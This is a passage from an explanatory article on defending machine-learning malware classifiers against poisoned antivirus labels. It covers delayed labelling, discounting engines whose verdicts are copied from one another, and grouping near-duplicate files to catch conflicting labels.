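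However, waiting can make copied mistakes worse. In Dr.Web's test, the number of products that flagged the harmless files grew over a week, and the German magazine's single false detection had spread to more than 20 engines after some months. A company that waited before labelling these files would have found more engines agreeing on the wrong label. There is also little reason to expect engines to drop a detection when the file contains a piece of known malware, as in AndroVenom, because the signature match is correct and only the conclusion about the whole app is wrong.

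Waiting to accept labels also slows the classifier's response to new malware. An operator could accept early labels for files from its own customers and wait longer to accept labels for files that strangers uploaded to a public service.

### Giving less weight to engines that agree too easily

Simply counting detections treats every engine's verdict as independent. Suppose the threshold is four detections, and one company wrongly flags a file. If three other companies repeat the mistake because they license its engine, the file is labeled malware because of a single error. An operator can look for engines that nearly always agree and count each group once, so this file would have one detection instead of four.

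After the 2013 attack, Microsoft stopped its automated system from giving files "credit" for other companies' detections. It also began requiring partners to state where the samples they shared had come from. These changes reduce the effect of copied verdicts but give up some useful information, since other companies often see new malware first.

Weighting would help less against Bi-Iocane, which has separate fragments for ten engines. Even if a few of those engines are grouped, a harmless program might still collect enough independent votes. Raising the threshold to 20 detections would exclude most of AndroVenom's apps, which averaged 13, but not a typical harmless program altered by Bi-Iocane. It would also exclude new malware that only a few engines recognize.

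### Finding near-copies with opposite labels

Both attacks leave a trace that doesn't depend on the engines. The altered files closely resemble the original program but have the opposite label. If the original is also in the training set, an operator can search for this conflict.

Lan and colleagues tried Deep k-NN, which removes files whose labels disagree with those of their closest neighbours. They used either 3 or 11 neighbours. With 100 poisoned copies of TikTok in the data, the attack still succeeded in at least 80% of runs at the 1% threshold, whichever classifier they used. The copies were one another's closest neighbours, so their labels seemed to agree. Even with no attack, the defence reduced the share of malware that one classifier caught at the stricter threshold from 67% to 19%.

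An operator can avoid this problem by grouping near-copies before comparing labels and giving each group the weight of one file, so that 100 copies of a target count as one. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or weight of similar files but did not test this. An attacker could make the copies less alike, but they would then resemble the target less and probably do less damage.

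A conflict within a group does not prove that a label is wrong, because criminals often hide real malware inside copies of popular programs. Deleting every such group would remove examples the classifier needs. The operator can instead run the disputed files in an isolated test environment or send them to an analyst. Running them would also expose some of the poison, since Bi-Iocane's files do not have to work and some of the ransomware variants on VirusTotal did not work. A file that runs without doing anything harmful is harder to judge, because some malware stays inactive when it detects it is being tested.
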